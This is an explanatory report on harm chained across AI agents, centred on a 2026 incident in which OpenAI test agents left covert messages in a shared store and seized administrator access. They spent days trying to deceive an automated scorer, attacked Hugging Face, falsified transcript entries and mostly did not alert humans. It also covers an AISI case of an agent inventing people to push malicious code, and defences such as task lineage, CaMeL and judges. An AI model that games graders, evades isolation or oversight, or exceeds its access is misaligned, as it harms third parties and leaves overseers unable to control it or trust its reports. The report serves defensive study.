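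A tendency to resist shutdown is different from harm that has occurred. Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that agents proposed in the benchmark tests, so an agent that carried on could do no damage. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, classifies the University of California study as a hazard because it describes a credible risk but no actual harm. OpenAI's agents did harm when they attacked Hugging Face, but nobody had ordered them to shut down.

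Whether an agent's tendency leads to harm depends on what the agent can access. If agent B had tried to protect agent A from shutdown but had been unable to change the off switch or the job queue, the attempt would not have harmed the bank.

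## Links between agents that nobody designed

Developers who restrict an agent usually decide which services it can use. But two agents that use the same service may be able to exchange information through it, even if the developer meant them to work alone. This is an unplanned channel, a route that the designers did not intend for communication between agents. It could be a file store or a cache, which keeps copies of recently fetched items to supply them faster next time.

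An unplanned channel can link separate agents into a chain that appears on no design diagram. Suppose 1,200 agents download software from the same store. The diagram shows 1,200 connections, one between each agent and the store. If the agents can also write to the store, any two of them can exchange messages through it, which adds 719,400 possible connections that are missing from the diagram.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026 and led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on the incident and the company's response. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research wrote the other. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,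 2026), reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and transcripts.

### From a missing file to an attack

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In most of these runs, each agent is supposed to work alone, often without access to the internet. The agents still need software packages, so OpenAI let them download packages from a store on its internal network. The table shows what agents did with that store and what people knew at the time. ExploitGym, which appears in the table, tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack.

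| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for each other in the store and began to reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent doing both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the store during an ExploitGym run | An alert about network scanning led responders to the notes, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
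| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders discovered the agents' administrator access, revoked credentials and rebuilt the store |
| 7–8 July | Set up new message boards in the rebuilt store | OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
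| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to start shutting down ExploitGym |
| 20 July | | The two companies found the same stolen credentials in their investigations |

The first note came from an agent in training that needed a file it couldn't get. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a request in the store. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login for the store, so they didn't have to break into anything. A permission check on each note would have found valid credentials and an approved service.

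OpenAI later found similar behaviour elsewhere in training. Typically, an agent left a note in a shared system as a reminder to itself, and another agent found it and inferred that it was not alone. OpenAI thinks the behaviour spread from exercises that trained models to collaborate through an official tool. In one training run, serious cases, such as sharing data, became much more common while the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, so a monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have missed the change.

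### Why the clean-up in July did not last

The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. They treated the incident as a break-in and closed the holes they had found. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the store erased the board only as a side effect. Because nobody had decided to close the channel, there was no reason to check that it stayed closed.

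The rebuild also did not change what an internal research model at OpenAI had learned from using the erased notes. OpenAI had trained the model while the first board existed, and some of the agents it launched after 7 July ran on that model.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of ExploitGym tests. One of them, stuck on an impossible task, noticed traces of other agents' downloads in the store and found a new way to leave messages there. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues also found another message board that other agents had set up about five hours earlier by a different method, though agents used it less. If OpenAI had blocked only the main board, the agents could probably have moved to another.

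Agents mostly used the board for tasks that were too hard for them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Removing those tasks would therefore have given agents much less reason to look for help, but the channel would still have been open.

### The handover to a successor

The agent that started the main board had a limited compute budget. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself, said it had the same task and a much larger budget, and asked for notes. The first agent decided the newcomer could take over its research and posted a file of findings and projects.

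The successor then divided the work among hundreds of agents. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had received work that originated with it. Stopping the first agent after the handover would have changed little, and a coordinated shutdown would have had to include the successor. But OpenAI had launched the two as independent attempts at the same test question, so only their own messages and transcripts recorded that one had inherited the other's work.

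Most of this work was an attempt to cheat on the test. Within hours, the agents had found the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the agents could have submitted the answers at once and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

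On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the agent obtained confidential files from Hugging Face's servers. After another agent reproduced the result and posted it, hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. About 700 took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

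Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. But Wijk and colleagues found only between three and six agents in the transcripts that thought of warning a human, and none of them did. Some thought reporting was not their task, or saw no easy way to do it. An operator can't assume that at least one agent in a large group will raise the alarm.

### How far the evidence goes

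The independent investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. Their remit covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's response. The account of which staff knew about the board, and when, therefore rests on OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

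Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and could read only a small part themselves. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators did not catch for some time, and the investigators acknowledge that they might not have noticed if the agents had misled them. The total numbers of agents and messages are probably close to correct, since the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. Claims about the motives of the agents in the transcripts are less certain, because they depend more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment.

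About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The ones Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, apparently aimed at the automated scorer, not human reviewers, but the researchers could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Either way, a reviewer with only one agent's transcript could not safely assume it was accurate.

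### Whether the harm was compositional

Many steps in this attack were harmful by themselves, such as using strangers' credentials and running code on another company's servers, so the attack does not fit the definition of compositional harm. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so nothing checked these actions before they took effect.

After the incident, OpenAI tested what those safeguards would have done. One of them, auto-review, has a second model examine any tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. Because OpenAI had improved its monitoring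 with this incident in mind, the estimate is weaker evidence of how well it would detect a new kind of misconduct. Still, both results are good evidence that single runs contained many signs of harm, and that much of the failure was an ordinary lack of checks.

Flagging most of the dangerous actions may not be enough when agents share what they find. Suppose a check blocks 99% of attempts at some harmful step, and its errors are independent. An isolated agent that tries once has a 1% chance of getting through. If 700 agents each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%, and any agent that succeeds can share the result with the rest. The real figure would be lower, because copies of one model rarely act independently. But the attack on Hugging Face's servers did spread this way. A single agent found the credentials and the first way in, and hundreds followed.

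Other steps fit the definition better because they harm nobody by themselves, such as requesting a missing file, reading a list of folders or giving a colleague one's notes. OpenAI described a case in which an agent had hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Checking the message alone would have revealed little wrong, but checking the code that followed could have stopped the agent.

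An agent that is supposed to be alone has no reason to address other agents, so a reviewer who read the first note in May could have noticed that something was wrong. But auto-review might never have received that note, because the agent wrote it with ordinary permissions. A check on every write to the store could have detected the channel, but it could not have shown who read the note or what they did as a result.

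### What required a joint view

The investigation shows how much investigators can miss when they see only some of the transcripts. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the intrusion. Of about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, OpenAI could trace only a quarter to agents in that set. At that stage, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They had seen the name "PHASEONE" in many messages and thought it meant a stage in some project. They learned only from the fuller set that it usually referred to the successor agent that was handing out the work.

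An unusual folder that appeared in a software store on 8 July could have been a minor misuse. But anyone who knew that agents had used the same store as a message board until 6 July would have had reason to suspect that they were doing so again. To make that connection automatically, OpenAI would have needed a record of the channels it had closed, similar to a record of halted tasks.

Material that agents leave behind can also connect runs that never overlap. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store to regain administrator control. Stopping every agent involved in the attack on Hugging Face would not have prevented this. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They reported on 23 July that they had shut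 down all work involving the research model and its relatives, but six days later they found another version still in use.

The team that saw the board in May, the responders in June and the leaders in July each knew part of what had happened. Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. The alert did not concern Hugging Face. OpenAI linked this activity to Hugging Face the next day, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

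But a lack of information does not explain every decision. The responders on 27 June knew that agents in the test were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. This showed that the isolation had failed, and a better overview would not have told them much more about the immediate danger. OpenAI is now writing rules under which unauthorised coordination between agents or runs can itself trigger an escalation. For the most severe alerts, it also expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so if it had been classed as one of the most severe, the responders would have had to pause the run.

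### A smaller case at the UK AI Security Institute

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had also coordinated across its test runs. AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately given the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents coordinated through the GitHub messages mentioned earlier, in which one agent also offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge.

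As at OpenAI, the most serious actions were harmful by themselves. An agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The coordination was far smaller in scale than at OpenAI. AISI warns that a few events under unusual test conditions don't show how often agents would behave like this elsewhere.

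AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its security monitoring detected one test system sending data through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour, then reviewed the full set of 122 for similar behaviour. The channel ran through a public website and the agents had not broken out of their sandboxes, so stronger isolation between the machines would not have closed it. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left there.

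## Recording what started what, and checking the effects

To link the steps of a chain reliably, a monitor needs records that software makes at each step, not just the agents' own accounts. At OpenAI, the agents' accounts were the only record of the handover.

### Task lineage

Engineers already keep such records for ordinary software. One click on a website can start work in dozens of services. To find where a request went wrong, engineers use distributed tracing, which passes identifiers along with the request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines one identifier for the whole trace and another for the operation that sent the request, called the parent. Each service passes on the first unchanged and replaces the second with an identifier for its own operation. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the documentation for an open-source tracing toolkit, describes how to assemble these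 records into a tree. The root is the operation without a parent, where the work began. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the scheme to AI agents, although the related *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* were still marked as in development in April 2026.

Task lineage applies the same idea to tasks. Each task carries its own identifier, its parent's and its root's. Suppose the bank's nightly check for failed payments, task N, created both job J and a report for the accounts department, and agent A split J into two batches. After the operator halts J, the records look like this:

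| Task | Parent | Root | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, nightly check | None | N | Running |
| J, resend 400 payments | N | N | Halted |
| J1, payments 1 to 240 | J | N | Done |
| J2, payments 241 to 400 | J | N | Waiting |
| P, report on failed payments | N | N | Running |

To keep the halt in force, the bank can now refuse any request to start a task if that task or any of its ancestors is halted, unless a named person has lifted the halt. This rule blocks J2, because its parent is halted, and does not affect P. Blocking everything with root N would have stopped the report as well. The checker therefore has to follow the parents one by one. Trace Context sends only the immediate parent with each request, so the bank has to store the links itself.

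The replacement job that pays the remaining 160 customers needs the exception because it would also descend from J. A named person lifts the halt for that job and leaves J halted. The bank should also repeat the check before each payment, in case somebody orders a halt after a task has started.

Tracing tools need some changes before they can enforce such a rule. Many record only a sample of requests to save money, and W3C warns that this leaves broken traces. If four services each independently recorded half of their requests, only one chain in 16 would be complete. That may be enough to find a slow server, but a link missing from a task's lineage lets the task start when it should be halted. W3C also warns that attackers can forge identifiers. An agent that writes its own request headers could name the wrong parent or omit it, so the harness or the queue has to fill in that field.

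A complete record of what triggered each action would also help human reviewers. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists the threat that approval screens show each agent's tools separately, so nobody sees the whole sequence when one agent's work triggers another's.

### A copied job has no parent

The rule on halted ancestors would not have stopped job K. Agent B read J's entry in the queue and wrote K from scratch, so K did not carry J's identifier. Under W3C's standard, a service that receives a request without identifiers starts a new trace, so K would have looked like the start of a new chain. A harness could record agent B's run as K's parent, but that run traces back to B's standing instruction to clear open jobs, which nobody had halted.

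OpenTelemetry offers a partial remedy for queued work. A "span link" connects an operation to an earlier one that caused it, even if the later operation starts much later and in a separate trace. With a link from K to J, the rule would have worked. But links are optional, and some program has to create them. If B had taken J from the queue and run it, the queue could have added the link automatically. Because B wrote a new job instead, the queue could not determine where the list of customers came from. The harness had shown J's entry to B before B wrote K, so it did have relevant information.

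### Labels that travel with the data

A data-flow label records that fact. It is a tag that software attaches to data and copies to everything made from that data, so an output carries the labels of everything that was read to produce it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how labels combine. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Carla may read a text made from both. If the labels instead list who may have written each document, the combined text's label lists all four people, because any of them could have influenced it.

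At the bank, a label could name the task that the data came from:

1. The queue attaches the label J to the entry it shows agent B.
2. B's context now contains the entry, so the context carries the label J as well as the label of B's standing instruction.
3. Everything B writes from then on carries both labels, including K.
4. The payment tool looks up K's labels in the record of halted tasks, finds J and refuses the job.

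Using new payment numbers or different wording would not change the label, because it depends on what B read, not what B wrote. The payment tool has to look up the status at the moment of payment so that it can stop K even if the operator halts J after B has read the entry.

The best-known label systems for agents, FIDES and CaMeL, defend against a different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. Their usual trust labels would not have stopped K, because bank staff had created J and J's list was genuine. But tests of the two systems give a good idea of the drawbacks of label tracking and where it fails.

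### The price of FIDES and CaMeL

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels the results of tool calls as trusted or untrusted. If a result is less trusted than the agent's context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, or ask a second, isolated model to extract something from it. Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against the policy.

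Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated tasks with planted attacks. An ordinary agent without label checks carried out 152 of the attacks. With the checks on, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any, but both completed fewer harmless tasks in most settings:

| Share of harmless tasks completed | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
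|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. Agent B's normal work is similar, since it reads jobs from a queue and acts on them. The bank would have to treat the queue as trusted, or B could do very little.

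CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that receives only the user's request and writes a short program determining which tools may run, and a second model that reads untrusted data but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before each tool call. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes but cannot add one.

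This protection requires more computation and can keep the agent from completing harmless tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. When *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on the banking tasks.

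Later designs reportedly have smaller drawbacks. With policies enforced, the label system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) completed roughly twice as many of the Slack tasks as CaMeL. *Kairos* (2026), which decides most cases without calling a model, used 17.7% more tokens on harmless runs. All these comparisons come from researchers presenting alternatives to CaMeL, so the exact gaps deserve some caution.

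Better models also reduce the performance loss. FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent with the same checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points when Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL to every agent in a group that handles industrial maintenance tasks. Success fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before they saw the data. Token overhead also depends on the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both systems to agents that operate a computer, and measured an overhead of 1.88 times for CaMeL's design and 29.6 times for FIDES's, which sends the full history to the planner again at every step.

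### Where the labels get lost

Both systems miss some indirect influence. Garby and colleagues showed that CaMeL's tracking can miss information that a program reveals through the branch it takes, and Costa and colleagues accept a similar gap in FIDES. Closing that gap completely would require forbidding almost every publicly visible action after an agent has read a secret. Few useful agents could meet this strict requirement, known as noninterference.

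Another limit, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), is that CaMeL's policies are "temporally local", because each one inspects a single tool call and its arguments. A rule about the sum of several payments would need a memory of the earlier calls. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could be extended to check the whole history of actions, but they did not test such policies.

The most serious gap for chains is at the handover between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that every agent in a group can track its own labels correctly while the group loses them. If an orchestrator puts text derived from untrusted data into a subagent's instruction, the subagent treats all of it as a trusted request. Multi-CaMeL, their extension of CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time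 without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents had crossed from one agent to another in this way. On the maintenance tasks, the extension lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average.

Multi-CaMeL covers only groups in which a parent agent calls a child and waits for its answer. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave message queues and shared storage to future work. The bank's agents were connected only by a queue, so the bank would have to make the queue store J's label and return it with the entry.

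### When labels spread too far

Labels accumulate unless somebody removes them, a problem known as label creep. Suppose agent B clears 50 jobs a night in one conversation, and J is the tenth. Every job B writes from then on carries J's label, so the payment tool refuses 41 jobs, 40 of them without good reason. If the harness instead starts B with an empty context for each job, only K, the job B writes from J, carries the label. This works only if the jobs are independent.

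Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far the arrangement of agents can limit the problem. In one set of runs, five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls, four of which introduced a sensitive label. When all messages passed through a central orchestrator, the share of calls affected by the label was about 5 percentage points higher than when agents that needed each other's results were directly connected. The orchestrator picks up labels from everything it forwards, which is a drawback of one of the most common ways of arranging agents.

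However, direct connections are harder to monitor. Five agents that can all contact each other have 10 connections, and 20 have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread. But even the best arrangement did not prevent it, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a safe way to remove labels. Their simulation contained no language models, and the size of these effects in real systems is still unknown.

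A more precise tracker could avoid attaching some labels in the first place. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined calls to language models in open-source programs and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Their tool uses the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much the model draws on each part of a text, to estimate which inputs affected the output. When set to miss about 1% of the real connections between inputs and outputs, it removed 44% to 66% of the false ones. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels.

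A 1% miss rate adds up over a long chain. If a label has to pass through ten model calls, and each independently has a 1% chance of dropping it, the label is lost in almost 10% of chains. Xu and colleagues' guarantee is also only an average over calls that resemble the ones used to calibrate the tool, and an attacker would look for calls that differ from those.

### Who may remove a label

Removing a label means accepting a risk, so it matters who decides to do it. Costa and colleagues would let a policy accept a yes-or-no answer extracted from untrusted text, because a single bit is too small to carry an attacker's instructions. This exemption would be a mistake for halted tasks, because a single bit can still restart a job. Suppose B asks the isolated model whether any failed payments are left in the queue, and the answer "yes" arrives without J's label. B could then compile K from the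 bank's customer database.

Garby and colleagues object to exemptions of this kind because a reviewer can't tell from a given run whether a label was removed as intended or by accident. In their programming language for agents, removing a label is an explicit step that an auditor can find. They also prove that marking data as trusted in this way does not weaken the protection of secrets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that human approval can help when an agent has a legitimate reason to release restricted data.

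At the bank, removing J's label from K has the same effect as lifting the halt for K, so it makes sense for the person with the authority to lift the halt to do it. Neither agent B nor a classifier that reads only B's explanation should be able to remove the label. The person deciding also needs to see J's record next to K's list of payees.

### A restart that no record connects

Sometimes a halted task restarts without a parent or label linking it to the original. Suppose that after the halt, an employee asks agent C to settle all outstanding payments from the day before. C has never read J. It builds its list from a database that still shows all 400 payments as failed, and describes the job in its own words. Only comparing the new task with the record of halted tasks could reveal the connection.

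For such a comparison, the record of halted tasks has to contain more than identifiers. J's entry should state the job's purpose, which 240 debts it had paid, who halted it and why, and who may lift the halt. The comparison can then be based on matching debts instead of similar wording.

False alarms are the main difficulty, because restarts are rare. Suppose a company creates 10,000 tasks a day, and 5 of them restart something that somebody halted. A matcher detects 90% of the restarts and wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks, which are harmless. On average, it catches 4.5 restarts a day and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 4 in every 100 alarms are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to examine, one person needs almost nine hours to check a day's alarms, and will soon expect each one to be false.

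The company can improve these odds by comparing fewer tasks. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 tasks involve the same accounts or files as a halted task, and all 5 restarts are among them.

| Tasks compared | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 4% |
| All 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 31% |
| 200 with shared accounts or files | 1% | 2 | 70% |
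| 200 with shared accounts or files | 5% | 10 | 32% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the third, because harmless tasks that involve the same accounts are the easiest to mistake for restarts. A person could still examine about 14 alarms a day with some care.

False positives become more likely as the record grows. If the chance of wrongly matching a new task with any one halted task is 0.001%, a record of 1,000 halted tasks brings the false positive rate to about 1%. The company therefore needs to close old entries, for example once every debt in J has been settled.

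### Checking the effects directly

An effect check tests the state of the world, such as which processes are running or what money has moved. It doesn't require knowing where a task came from or relying on what the agents report, so it is also useful when logs are unreliable, as in the OpenAI incident, where some transcripts contained falsified entries.

Different conditions would have given the bank very different protection:

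| Condition | Source of evidence | Result at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| No debt is paid twice | The payment tool's ledger | Blocks the 240 duplicates and lets the other 160 payments through |
| No process of a halted task is alive | The operating system's list of processes | Passes, because agent A has stopped and K doesn't exist yet |
| The total paid stays within the total owed | The ledger's running total | Stops K after 160 payments |

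The limit on the total caps the bank's loss, but only the condition on each debt prevents K from paying the wrong customers. Suppose all the debts are the same size and K follows J's original order. K then starts with customers whom agent A has already paid. By the time it reaches the limit, 160 customers have received their money twice, and the 160 who were waiting still have nothing.

The check and the action also have to be a single step. In the shared budget example, two purchasing agents might check the £10,000 budget at the same moment, find that nothing has been spent, and each spend £5,500, together exceeding the budget. To prevent this, the purchasing tool has to reserve the money as it checks the balance, so that the second agent finds only £4,500 available.

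Simple conditions can produce false positives too. If a customer's bank returns a payment, the payment has to be sent again, and a rule against paying the same debt twice would block it unless the ledger had recorded the return.

Testing an effect against a condition can be much easier than solving the task, the same advantage Lu sees in an independent verifier. A network rule can block internet access without any information about how an agent plans to use it. Vetting K takes 400 look-ups in a ledger, whether a ten-line script or the most capable model wrote it. A simple program can therefore constrain an agent that is far better at planning than the program's author.

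Lu notes that this advantage doesn't extend to every safety property, and that a passed check confirms only the condition it tested. A payment run can satisfy all three conditions in the table and still send every payment to an account that a fraudster has substituted. The bank could add a condition about recently changed account details, but that would cover only one more kind of fraud.

No simple test can determine whether staff salaries influenced a public report, whether two hospital exports reveal a patient's diagnosis, or whether moderation bots have shifted users' opinions too far. Checks on such harms need judgment, from a person or from a model that reviews the whole plan.

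### Keeping the records out of the agents' reach

All these checks fail if an agent can edit what they rely on. In Lu's design for safety tests, monitors and records are outside the agents' environment and receive information through a one-way channel. Lu applies the same restriction to agents that help run the test, because they may also behave unsafely.

At the bank, this means the harness and the queue write the lineage, the payment tool writes the ledger, and only authorised staff can add or lift a halt, using their own logins. An agent's message that a manager has lifted the halt should not lift it. The records also need to be on separate machines, with separate credentials, from the tools that agents use every day. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of the software store they shared, so they could have changed a record of halted tasks if it had been kept there.

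Shared logins also weaken records. All of OpenAI's agents used the same login for the store, so the login alone could not show which agent had written a note. In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, and routing tool calls through a gateway that can inspect them. The gateway would also be a good place to record lineage and labels, since it could do so without relying on the agent.

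It is harder to decide whether agents should be able to read the records. Lu hides a monitor's findings from the agents under test so that the agents cannot adapt to them. But agent B made an honest mistake, and would probably have left J alone if the queue had shown that an operator had halted J. The bank could let agents see that a task is halted while hiding how the matcher recognises a restart.

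The bank also has to decide what happens when a record is unavailable. If the payment tool can't reach the record of halted tasks, it can refuse all payments, which delays salaries, or allow them all, which removes the protection. Refusing is safer for a short outage, especially since agents can cause outages themselves, as OpenAI's did when they overloaded the store. The bank would face this choice less often if it kept a second, read-only copy of the record and new halts reached that copy within seconds.

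## Judging a whole plan or run

When no fixed rule exists, as with the two hospital exports, a developer can show several steps at once to a judge, a person or language model that decides whether the steps' combined effect is acceptable. A judge can detect harm that single-step checks cannot, but only if it is shown evidence of that harm.

Suppose the bank has a model judge each of agent B's plans before B may act. The judge receives B's standing instruction to clear open jobs, the queue entry listing J as open, and the text of K. K would do exactly what J was for, so even a careful judge would approve it. If the judge also learns that an operator halted J, it has a reason to object. It still needs agent A's payment log to work out that K would pay 240 customers twice. Giving the judge these two records would help much more than replacing it with a better model.

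### Before, during or after the run

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) sort methods by whether they check an agent's plan before, during or after execution. A judge can work at any of these stages but has a different weakness at each.

| When the judge reads | What it receives | What it can still prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
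| Before any step starts | The plan and any records supplied with it | All of the harm | Results of the steps, later changes to the plan, later events |
| During the run | The steps so far and their results | Harm from steps that have not yet taken effect | Steps still to come |
| After the run | The full log and the outcome | Repetition, and effects that somebody can still cancel | Anything the log omits |

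Judging before the run is the only way to prevent all of the harm, but the approval can go out of date. If an operator halts a job five minutes after the judge approves a plan that depends on it, the judge's reasoning no longer holds. The agent may also depart from the plan. Lu points out that an agent whose first approach fails can make a new plan, try another tool or delegate within the same run. A developer can require a new judgment whenever the plan changes, but an agent that replans at every step then needs a judgment at every step. Longer plans are also harder to judge in advance. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* that models given longer batches of planned actions rejected more harmless batches as well as more harmful ones, largely because they could not yet see the results of the earlier actions.

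A judge that reads during the run does see those results. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 2,300 runs to read the history after every step and either let the run continue or raise an alarm, naming the step and the agent at fault. The model looks for the decisive error, roughly the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. When it misjudged where the error was, it was typically about a third as far off as the best of the larger commercial models they tested.

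Like any alarm, this one comes too late to stop the step the judge has just read. If B writes and sends K in a single tool call, the money has gone by the time the judge reads the call. For payments, the judge therefore has to be a gate that checks the call before it runs, like OpenAI's auto-review.

Stopping bad steps also doesn't guarantee a good result. In one experiment cited in a review by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding rests on a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of their review's main findings the lowest certainty rating. They consider monitoring during the run the most mature approach, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches. They rank enforcing safety over whole plans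 among the most important open problems.

A judge that reviews a run after it ends has the most evidence, but it is too late to stop the run. The next morning, it would find that the bank had made 640 payments for 400 debts, and it could trace the extra 240 to a job that an operator had halted. The money would already have gone, but the bank could correct the queue before the same thing happened again.

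### The cost of reading everything again

The price of judging during the run depends mainly on how often the judge rereads the history. Suppose a run has 20 steps of 2,000 tokens each, a token being a word or part of a word. Reading each step once takes 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 tokens. A judge that rereads the whole history at every step reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 40,000 at the last, for a total of

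2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2,000 × 210 = 420,000 tokens.

Rereading the history at every step takes 10.5 times as many tokens as reading it once, and the ratio grows with the length of the run. With 100 steps, a single reading takes 200,000 tokens, while rereading at every step takes 10.1 million. A judge that reads the history only at every fifth step of the shorter run needs 100,000 tokens, but four steps can take effect between readings.

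Developers can reduce the computation needed to judge a whole run in several ways. *AgentTrust* (2026), which notes that a typical session with Anthropic's Claude Code reaches more than 100,000 tokens, stores earlier verdicts and has the judge examine mainly what has changed. *SciTrace* (2026), a safety system for agents that do scientific research, carries a running account of risk from one stage to the next. Its judge of whole tool chains caught 78.8% of the compositional cases that single-step monitors had missed. But a running account has to preserve details whose importance becomes clear only later. In the bank's case, for example, "Agent A has stopped" would correctly summarize the first half but would not help anyone judge K.

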